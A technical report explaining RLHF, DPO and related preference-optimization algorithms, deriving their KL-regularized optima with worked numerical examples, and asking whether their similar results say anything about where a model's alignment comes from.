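# Does a Shared KL-Regularized Objective Explain Why Preference Algorithms Give Similar Results?

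## Preference training and the similarity to be explained

Preference training is a late stage in building an AI assistant. Developers ask people which of two responses from a language model they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. The best-known algorithm for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second neural network and runs a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler algorithm introduced in 2023, minimizes a single loss on a fixed dataset, and more than twenty variants have followed it. Although the algorithms look quite different, they often produce models of about the same quality when researchers start from the same model and the same preferences. The two main explanations for this disagree about what we can conclude from the similarity.

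### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution the policy, written π(y|x). Every stage of training changes these probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly web text. The resulting base model has learned a lot, but it continues text even when a user would want an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and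 a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. People, or now often other models, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before, except that only the responses count toward the loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. Tülu 3 used about a million examples. After SFT the model answers questions the way an assistant does, but it has only learned to imitate examples, which don't show whether one passable answer is better than another.

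Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between responses. By 2026, leading developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so preference training is one of several stages. This report asks why different algorithms for the preference stage give similar results.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as preferred. One of Lambert's example prompts is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt response tells the user to practice the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one first acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing the main points, and resting. If the judge prefers the warm response, it is called y_w, for winner, and the blunt one is called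 y_l, for loser.

Unlike a board game, a conversation has no built-in score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem without a reward function, so the reward has to come from human data. Preference training collects comparisons rather than scores because people compare more consistently than they rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Comparisons are also noisy. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

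A mathematical model of preferences therefore has to leave room for noise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance at a score gap of 1 and an 88% chance at a gap of 2. Adding ten points to both scores does not change these probabilities, so only differences between scores matter. Giving each response a single score is a strong assumption, because it rules out cycles in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

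### The pair in RLHF

RLHF uses the pair in two steps. The first produces a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an SFT model by removing the last layer, the one that predicts tokens, and training the network to output one number. Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the warm response 0.2 and the blunt one 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula this amounts to a 43% chance that the labeler picks the warm response. The labeler did pick it, so training pushes the first score up and the second down, by reducing the loss

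−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

averaged over the whole dataset. The InstructGPT dataset had 33,000 prompts for this step, and labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The finished reward model can score responses that no human has ever read, and the second step depends on that.

The second step is reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model. It receives the prompt about the presentation and writes a new response, which may resemble neither of the two in the pair. The reward model scores this response, and PPO then makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. This repeats with new prompts. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any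 human labels.

With nothing to restrain it, this loop goes wrong. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it does so best on text like its own training data. A policy that strays far enough will come upon responses that score well and read badly; Lambert's examples of such runs include repeated text and sudden switches of language. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a frozen model, the reference policy π_ref. What it maximizes is

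average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words: take responses from the trained policy, work out for each how many times more probable it is under the trained policy than under the reference, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average. In symbols, for a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

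The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference almost never would.

The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Suppose the warm and blunt responses were the only two possible, the reference policy gave each half the time, and the warm one scored 1 point higher. Giving the warm response 80% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.3, with a divergence of 0.19. Giving it every time would raise the reward by 0.5, with a divergence of 0.69. If β is 0.1, giving it every time is better, with a net gain of 0.43 against 0.28. If β is 1, giving it every time produces a net loss of 0.19, while giving it 80% of the time still gains 0.11. A larger β therefore keeps the best policy closer to the reference policy. For any given β, one policy has the highest average reward after the penalty, and it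 has an exact formula.

### The pair in DPO

DPO dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on the pairs themselves. For the pair about the presentation, the algorithm computes the probability of the warm response and of the blunt one, each under the current policy and again under the frozen reference. It puts these four numbers into the loss

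−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the reward model's loss with each response's score replaced by β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Because this term takes the place of the score, the policy serves as its own reward model.

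At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the warm response a 50% chance of winning. Training then raises the warm response's probability relative to that of the blunt one, with the strongest updates on pairs that the policy's implicit scores put in the wrong order. If β is 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, that shift spread over fifty tokens is a factor of only about 1.22 for each.

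This loss contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly through π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless present DPO as a way of optimizing the same objective as RLHF, reward minus the KL penalty, and the first of the two explanations rests on that claim. However, PPO trains online, on responses sampled from the current policy during training, whereas DPO in its basic form trains offline, on responses collected beforehand, and so gets no feedback on what the current policy would write.

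### Which model is the reference

Both algorithms use a reference model, π_ref, but which model that is varies between papers and is easy to mistake. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four samples, then applied the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their reference for summarization was the pretrained model, but for the tasks on writing style they first fine-tuned it on a collection of books. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT on human demonstrations before preference training and penalized departures from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues also used the SFT model as the reference in 2023, though they called it the "base reference policy". Where no SFT model existed, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, another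 name for the SFT model, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

People still loosely call the reference policy the base model, which is misleading because SFT shaped it as well as pretraining. A policy that stays close to its reference stays close to what the two stages produced together. If the SFT examples were already polite and careful, much of the reference's politeness and care may come from them rather than from pretraining.

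### What there is to explain

Comparisons of preference algorithms usually hold the starting model and the data fixed, so any differences in the results come from the algorithm, its settings or chance. In a typical design, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares a range of algorithms, including DPO and its relatives IPO, KTO and SimPO, on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after SFT on a public set of conversations. The preference training uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model judged the responses.

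Preference algorithms often produce similar results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports an effect of about one percentage point from changing the loss function, compared with roughly fifty from changing the size of the model. Lambert also considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data, although he adds that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO. The similarity to be explained is therefore approximate and mostly limited to test scores, since two models with the same score can still give different answers to the same user.

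Under the shared-objective explanation, the algorithms give similar results because they approximate the same optimum, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Under the pretraining explanation, the results are similar because pretraining, or the SFT that follows it, had already determined the model's behavior and left the algorithms little to change.

Suppose several preference algorithms all turn the same model into an equally honest and considerate assistant. The model may have acquired its honesty in pretraining, before any of the algorithms ran. But if the algorithms are all solving the same problem, they would agree just as well had the honesty come from the preference data. Their agreement is therefore evidence for pretraining only to the extent that a shared objective would not have produced it anyway. This matters because a developer who wants good behavior to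 last needs to know whether to focus on the pretraining text, the SFT examples or the preference pairs.

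## The shared optimum and the algorithms that have it

The best policy under RLHF's KL-penalized reward has an explicit formula, and DPO is derived by solving that formula for the reward. Several algorithms related to DPO have a different optimum, so the shared-objective explanation applies to fewer algorithms than their similarity to DPO suggests.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt x and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. RLHF then maximizes

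Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing each weight by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

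π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to maximize becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues take this result from earlier work in reinforcement learning and prove it with a similar argument.

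π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, up to normalization. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe π* as a weighted geometric average of the reference policy, with weight 1, and the distribution proportional to exp(r), with weight 1/β. Because the two are multiplied, a response that the reference policy never produces has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

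Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference mostly writes the worst one. At β = 1 the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying gives weights of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15, and dividing by that sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Other values of β give quite different policies:

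| Policy | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| π* at β = 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| π* at β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 |

At β = 1, the optimum has a divergence of 0.30 from the reference and a reward of 0.77 after the penalty. Staying at the reference would score 0.50. Always giving response 3 would earn the full reward of 2, but the penalty of 2.30 would bring the score down to −0.30.

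### How DPO uses the formula

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 responses of fifty tokens alone. PPO avoids this sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy to increase the reward model's score minus β log(π/π_ref).

DPO avoids the sum by algebra. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

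r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log[ π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The right-hand side now depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π* with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss, in which each response's score is β times its log-ratio, log(π/π_ref).

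In the three-response example, these scores recover the reward gaps. At β = 1 the log-ratios of π* are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, so the gap between responses 3 and 1 is 2, which is the true reward gap. At β = 0.25 the log-ratios are −5.75, −1.75 and 2.25, so the same gap is 8, and multiplying it by β gives 2 again.

The individual scores don't match the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, since each is lower by β log Z(x). Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that comparisons reveal the gaps between rewards, but the rewards themselves only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect π*, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by writing rewards as log-ratios. Among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has this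 form, provided the reference gives every response nonzero probability.

### What the equivalence proves

RLHF and DPO with the same reference and the same β have exactly the same optimum, π* for people's true scores, if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, data is unlimited, the comparisons cover every response the reference can produce, and the reward model and the policy can represent any function.

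Coverage matters because DPO constrains only the odds between responses that appear in the data. Suppose people never compare response 3 with anything. At β = 1, the DPO loss then fixes the odds between responses 1 and 2 at 0.28:0.38 and leaves response 3 free. The policies (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), (0.42, 0.58, 0.00) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) all minimize the loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) constructs a similar case for a close relative of DPO. RLHF would still settle on one policy because its reward model outputs some score for response 3, but no comparison involving response 3 would support that score.

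RLHF and DPO can share an optimum even when data is limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two optima coincide whenever RLHF's reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons that DPO uses, so a misleading sample would mislead both algorithms in the same way. However, the proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores, and on real datasets it often doesn't. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each conversation ends with a single pair of responses, so the preferred response has won its only comparison. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows without limit, and the trained model depends on how and when training stops.

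RLHF and DPO agree even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, since the same proof holds for any pattern of preferences. But the optimum they share then depends partly on how researchers chose the comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is independent of which responses people compare if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal and the optimum is the reference policy. If response 3 rarely appears, nearly all comparisons are between 1 and 2, and response 1 scores almost 1.39 points higher than response 2. RLHF and DPO would agree with each other on either dataset, but the optima for the two datasets would still differ if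 researchers collected more data with the same mix of pairs.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues, with a theorem, that the two algorithms optimize the same objective only if π* also gives the preferred response in every pair the higher probability. The three-response example violates this condition at β = 1. People prefer response 3 to response 2, yet π* gives response 2 a probability of 0.38 and response 3 a probability of 0.34. The reference favored response 2 by three to one, and a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of response 3 over response 2 by only 2.72.

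DPO still has its optimum at exactly this policy. People choose response 3 over response 2 in 73% of comparisons, and the loss on that pair is lowest when the log-ratio gap is 1, which again means odds of 0.34 to 0.38. The derivation only requires the odds of the preferred response over the other to be higher than under the reference. Under π* they always are, as Yang and colleagues' formula for the optimum implies, so the equivalence doesn't need the extra condition. Their analysis does show that the optimum can rank a pair the wrong way when the reference is bad enough and β is high enough. They accept that this is the correct trade-off between reward and penalty for RLHF, and DPO makes the same trade-off.

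### IPO: the same penalty with another reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are nearly unanimous. In their general objective, p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response. The objective averages an increasing function of p and subtracts a KL penalty, whose coefficient τ plays the role of β. If the function is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), it equals a score difference under the Bradley-Terry model, and the optimum is π*. But log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1, and no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. IPO instead uses p itself, which can't exceed 1.

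*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward, a response's expected win rate against the reference policy. The optimum has the same exponential form as RLHF's, π_ref · exp(win rate/τ), rescaled to sum to 1.

The difference is easiest to see with two responses that appear equally often in the data. DPO's loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals the observed preference rate p, so its optimal log-ratio gap is log(p/(1−p))/β. For IPO, the win rates differ by p − 0.5, so the optimal log-ratio gap is (p − 0.5)/τ. The last column sets τ to a quarter of β, which brings the two gaps closest when people are almost evenly split.

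| Preference rate | DPO's optimal gap | IPO's optimal gap | IPO's gap if τ = β/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41/β | 0.10/τ | 0.40/β |
| 0.8 | 1.39/β | 0.30/τ | 1.20/β |
| 0.99 | 4.60/β | 0.49/τ | 1.96/β |

No choice of τ makes the columns match, because DPO's number is about four times IPO's at a rate of 0.6 and more than nine times at 0.99. With a suitable τ, the two are still nearly interchangeable for contested pairs, but they differ more for near-unanimous ones. At a rate of exactly 1, DPO's optimum always gives the winner, whatever the value of β, while IPO's gap reaches only 0.5/τ.

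IPO's optimum also depends on which responses people compare, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the three-response example, if all responses are equally common in the comparisons, the win rates are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. These are evenly spaced, like the rewards, so IPO with τ at about a fifth of β would reproduce π*. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, which mostly writes response 1, the win rates are 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80. The gaps are now uneven, at 0.22 and 0.18, so no τ reproduces π*. Chen and colleagues prove that under Bradley-Terry preferences, IPO still raises better responses more, relative to the reference, no matter how the comparisons are sampled.

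### KTO: a loss with no balancing point

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses that people have labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). The loss borrows from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A response's score is again its log-ratio, and the reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In practice, training code estimates this divergence from mismatched prompts and outputs in the same batch (*SLIME*, 2026). KTO subtracts the reference point from the log-ratio, multiplies the difference by β and applies the logistic function σ. Training raises the result for desirable responses and lowers it for undesirable ones.

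DPO takes the logarithm of σ and KTO does not, which is enough to change the optimum. Suppose 60% of people find a response desirable and 40% find it undesirable, the two labels have equal weight, and the reference point stays fixed. If u stands for the number that goes into σ, the average value that KTO maximizes is

0.6 · σ(u) + 0.4 · σ(−u) = 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(u)

This keeps rising with u, so the 40% and the 60% do not balance at any finite score. With logarithms around both σ terms, as in DPO, they balance at u = 0.41.

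For a prompt with two responses and a 60% majority, the optimal KTO policy under these assumptions therefore always gives the response the majority prefers, at any β. Changing the weights of the two labels moves the threshold away from 50% but doesn't create a balancing point. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that β has a similar effect to the β in DPO, which limits drift from the reference. That can be true during training, because β affects how soon the updates fade as the log-ratio grows, and a run of limited length may stop well short of the extreme. KTO therefore has a different optimum from DPO, although both measure reward in the same way.

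### SimPO, ORPO and fine-tuning on the winners

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy from the loss:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. Training still starts from the SFT model, but the loss contains no penalty for moving away from it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that one can treat SimPO as having a uniform reference policy, which gives every response the same probability.

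With a margin of zero and three responses of one token each, SimPO's optimum in the running example at β = 1 is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), compared with (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) for π*. SimPO's optimum does not retain the reference's strong preference for response 1. A positive margin widens the gaps between responses further. Length also affects the optimum, because SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token. For two fifty-token responses whose scores differ by 1, SimPO requires a gap of 50/β in total log-probability, whereas DPO requires 1/β plus the reference's gap.

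Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) has no reference policy either, and in its original form no separate SFT stage. Its loss adds an SFT term on the preferred response to a preference term:

−log π(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

The odds of a response are π/(1−π). With the SFT term alone, the policy would match the distribution of preferred responses in the data. The preference term moves differences in log-odds toward the differences in people's scores, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate stage and added a β to compare it with DPO on equal terms, but their version still has no reference policy in its loss.

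The simplest related method is SFT on only the preferred responses, which Rafailov and colleagues used as a baseline. If the pairs come from the reference policy, the optimal SFT policy multiplies each response's reference probability by twice that response's win rate. In the example this gives (0.47, 0.37, 0.16). Since a win rate can't exceed 1, SFT can at most double a response's probability, however much people like it, and it has no β to strengthen the effect.

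### GRPO and the missing KL term

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the online algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also penalizes departures from the reference policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO has a different solution from RLHF, although it looks like RLHF with a different way of estimating the reward.

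They look for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO's update leaves unchanged, and leave out the clipping that limits the size of single updates. For large groups, every response that keeps some probability satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / ( 1 − (r(x,y) − m) / (β s) )

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. The exponential of RLHF has become a function of the form 1/(1−z). Solving this for the three-response example at β = 1 gives about (0.23, 0.22, 0.55). Response 2 has dropped below its reference probability of 0.30, because its reward of 1 is less than the policy's average of 1.32. Under π* it rises to 0.38.

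Part of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the size of the rewards irrelevant. Suppose a question has two possible answers and β is 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from Hugging Face's TRL training library. With large groups, GRPO's solution gives the better answer at least 99.8% of the time, even if that answer's reward is only 0.001 higher, provided that the reference gives it any probability. Under π* at the same β, a reward gap of 0.001 multiplies the better answer's odds by just 1.03.

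The rest of the difference from RLHF comes from GRPO's penalty. It is meant to estimate the usual KL divergence, and the estimate is correct on average when the samples come from the current policy. But optimization follows the penalty's gradient, which at a stationary policy is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation gives a solution of the same form as RLHF's. Subtracting a group average that includes the response itself shrinks the reward slightly, so with groups of four the corrected algorithm has the same optimum as RLHF with a β one third higher.

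Some training recipes omit the KL penalty. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) runs GRPO with a KL weight of zero, and four of its twenty DPO variants (SimPO, ORPO, CPO and AlphaPO) have no reference policy. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which gives a policy that moves far from its starting point less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward than a learned reward model would. The GRPO runs are therefore weak evidence about preference training, and they don't show how commercial developers set the KL weight.

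Without the penalty, any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is optimal. In the running example, that means giving response 3 every time. If responses 2 and 3 both had the top reward, every mixture of the two would be equally good, and the mixture training reached would depend on where it started and which responses it happened to sample. Adding a penalty, however small, would make π* keep the reference's three-to-one ratio between them.

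### How much of the family shares the optimum

The table gives each algorithm's optimum under ideal conditions. The example column uses the three responses above, with β or τ set to 1, pairs sampled from the reference policy, and large groups for GRPO.

| Algorithm | Reference policy in the objective | Optimum | Same as π*? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | Yes | π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled | Yes | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
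| DPO | Yes | π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled | Yes | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| IPO | Yes | π_ref · exp(win rate/τ), rescaled | Nearly, for contested pairs and a suitable τ | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |
| KTO | Yes | Log-ratios pushed toward extremes by majority label | No | No simple formula |
| SimPO | No | exp(r/β), rescaled, for one-token responses and no margin | Only if the reference is uniform | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
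| ORPO | No | Compromise between imitation and preference terms | No | Depends on λ |
| GRPO with KL term | Yes | π_ref / (1 − standardized reward/β) | No, unless modified | 0.23, 0.22, 0.55 |
| GRPO without KL term | No | Any policy that always earns the top reward | No | 0, 0, 1 |
| SFT on preferred responses | No | Distribution of preferred responses | No | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 |

PPO with a KL penalty and DPO therefore have exactly the same optimum. IPO's optimum is approximately the same, and the other algorithms, in their usual form, have different ones. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, PPO, DPO, IPO and GRPO with its KL term all give higher-reward responses a larger increase in probability relative to the reference model, though the size of the change differs between algorithms. This shared ordering may be enough to produce similar test scores. But if KTO, SimPO or GRPO without a penalty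 also produces a model much like DPO's, a shared optimum can't explain the similarity.

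## What agreement between algorithms says about the source of alignment

If PPO and DPO would give similar results whether a model's good behavior came from pretraining or from the preference data, their agreement is not evidence for either source.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The algorithms share an objective: the same reward, minus the same KL penalty, with the same reference policy.
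2. People's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Training brings every policy close to the optimum.
4. The measurements reflect the policy, so that similar policies get similar results and different policies get different ones.

The premises imply that the results agree. None of them is about where the good behavior came from, so the results would agree whatever its source.

The shared-objective premise holds fully only for DPO and for PPO with a KL penalty, and approximately for IPO.

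The Bradley-Terry premise is doubtful when preferences come from many raters, as they do when developers collect them at scale. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call it unreasonable in that setting in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet in the combined data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. RLHF and DPO still share an optimum on any given set of such comparisons, so objections to Bradley-Terry matter most when the algorithms learn from different comparisons.

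Limited data, poor coverage and imperfect optimization are reasons to doubt the premise about training. Swamy and colleagues prove another version of the result that RLHF and DPO share an optimum, this time for limited data. Their proof assumes that optimization is exact, that reward models and policies can express the same rewards, and that the policy class contains the optimum. But in their summarization experiments, online training beat offline training even when both used the same SFT model and preference data.

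The measurement premise fails if a benchmark gives the same score to policies that behave very differently. The algorithms would then seem to agree even though their policies differ, and neither a common optimum nor pretraining would be needed to explain the apparent agreement.

### Two starting models with the same end point

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* separates the contribution of the starting model from that of the preferences:

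log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response can therefore be common under π* because the reference policy already favored it, because people prefer it, or both.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one good and one bad. One reference policy gives the good response 90% of the time and another gives it 5% of the time. With a suitable reward for each policy, both lead to an optimum that gives the good response 95% of the time.

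| | 90% start | 5% start |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a good response before training | 9 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds at the optimum | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Factor by which the odds grow | 2.11 | 361 |
| Gap in r/β (logarithm of the factor) | 0.75 | 5.89 |
| KL divergence of the optimum from the start | 0.017 nats | 2.65 nats |

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the bad response has a reward of zero, the three terms for the good response are −0.11 + 0.75 − 0.69 when it starts at 90% and −3.00 + 5.89 − 2.94 when it starts at 5%. Both sums are −0.05, the logarithm of 0.95.

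These numbers don't require extreme preferences. If β is 0.1, the reward gaps are 0.075 and 0.59. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people then choose the good response in 52% of comparisons for the model that starts with 90% good responses, and in 64% for the model that starts with 5%. With a penalty this weak, a 64% majority is enough to make a model that nearly always responds badly respond well nearly every time.

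Every algorithm that reaches the optimum produces 95% good responses, whether the model starts at 90% with the weaker preferences or at 5% with the stronger ones. Measuring the starting model once would show which case applies, but testing ten algorithms instead of two would not. Swapping the preferences would also distinguish the cases, because the weaker preferences would take the 5% start only to 10%, while the stronger ones would take the 90% start to 99.97%.

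This ambiguity extends beyond the example. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the model it started from. Any starting model that gives every response some probability could therefore have led to the same final model under a suitable reward. So describing a model only as "the optimum of a KL-penalized objective" doesn't distinguish it from any other fine-tuned model. The shared-objective explanation is informative only because it claims that the algorithms fit the same reward to the same preferences.

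### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

Bayesian inference multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to give posterior probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π* is a posterior of this form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The 90% start has prior odds of 9 to 1 and evidence worth a factor of 2.11, while the 5% start has prior odds of 1 to 19 and evidence worth a factor of 361.

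Two statisticians who start with the same prior and the same evidence will report the same posterior if they both calculate correctly. Their agreement is a check on the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the prior or the evidence influenced the posterior more. The same is true of two algorithms that reach π*.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why RLHF needs the KL penalty even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The target is a whole distribution over responses, not just the best one. They also separate choosing the target from approximating it. A developer can choose a target that doesn't capture what people want, or choose a good target and approximate it poorly. Agreement between algorithms is mainly evidence about the approximation, since algorithms with the same badly chosen target would also agree.

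PPO approximates the target by changing the model's weights, but a developer could also leave the weights alone and filter the model's responses. If 5% of the responses are good to begin with, a filter that keeps every good response and one in 361 bad ones produces 95% good responses, and it draws about 19 samples for each one it keeps. Such a filter would agree with PPO and DPO without any training of the policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, so the equivalence is not limited to single responses.

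The Bayesian reading has limits. In ordinary inference, doubling the evidence moves the posterior further, but doubling the number of comparisons at the same preference rates leaves r, and therefore π*, unchanged. The strength of the evidence depends instead on β, which the developer sets. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, and offers little help in choosing settings. These gaps concern the course of training more than the policy it would eventually reach.

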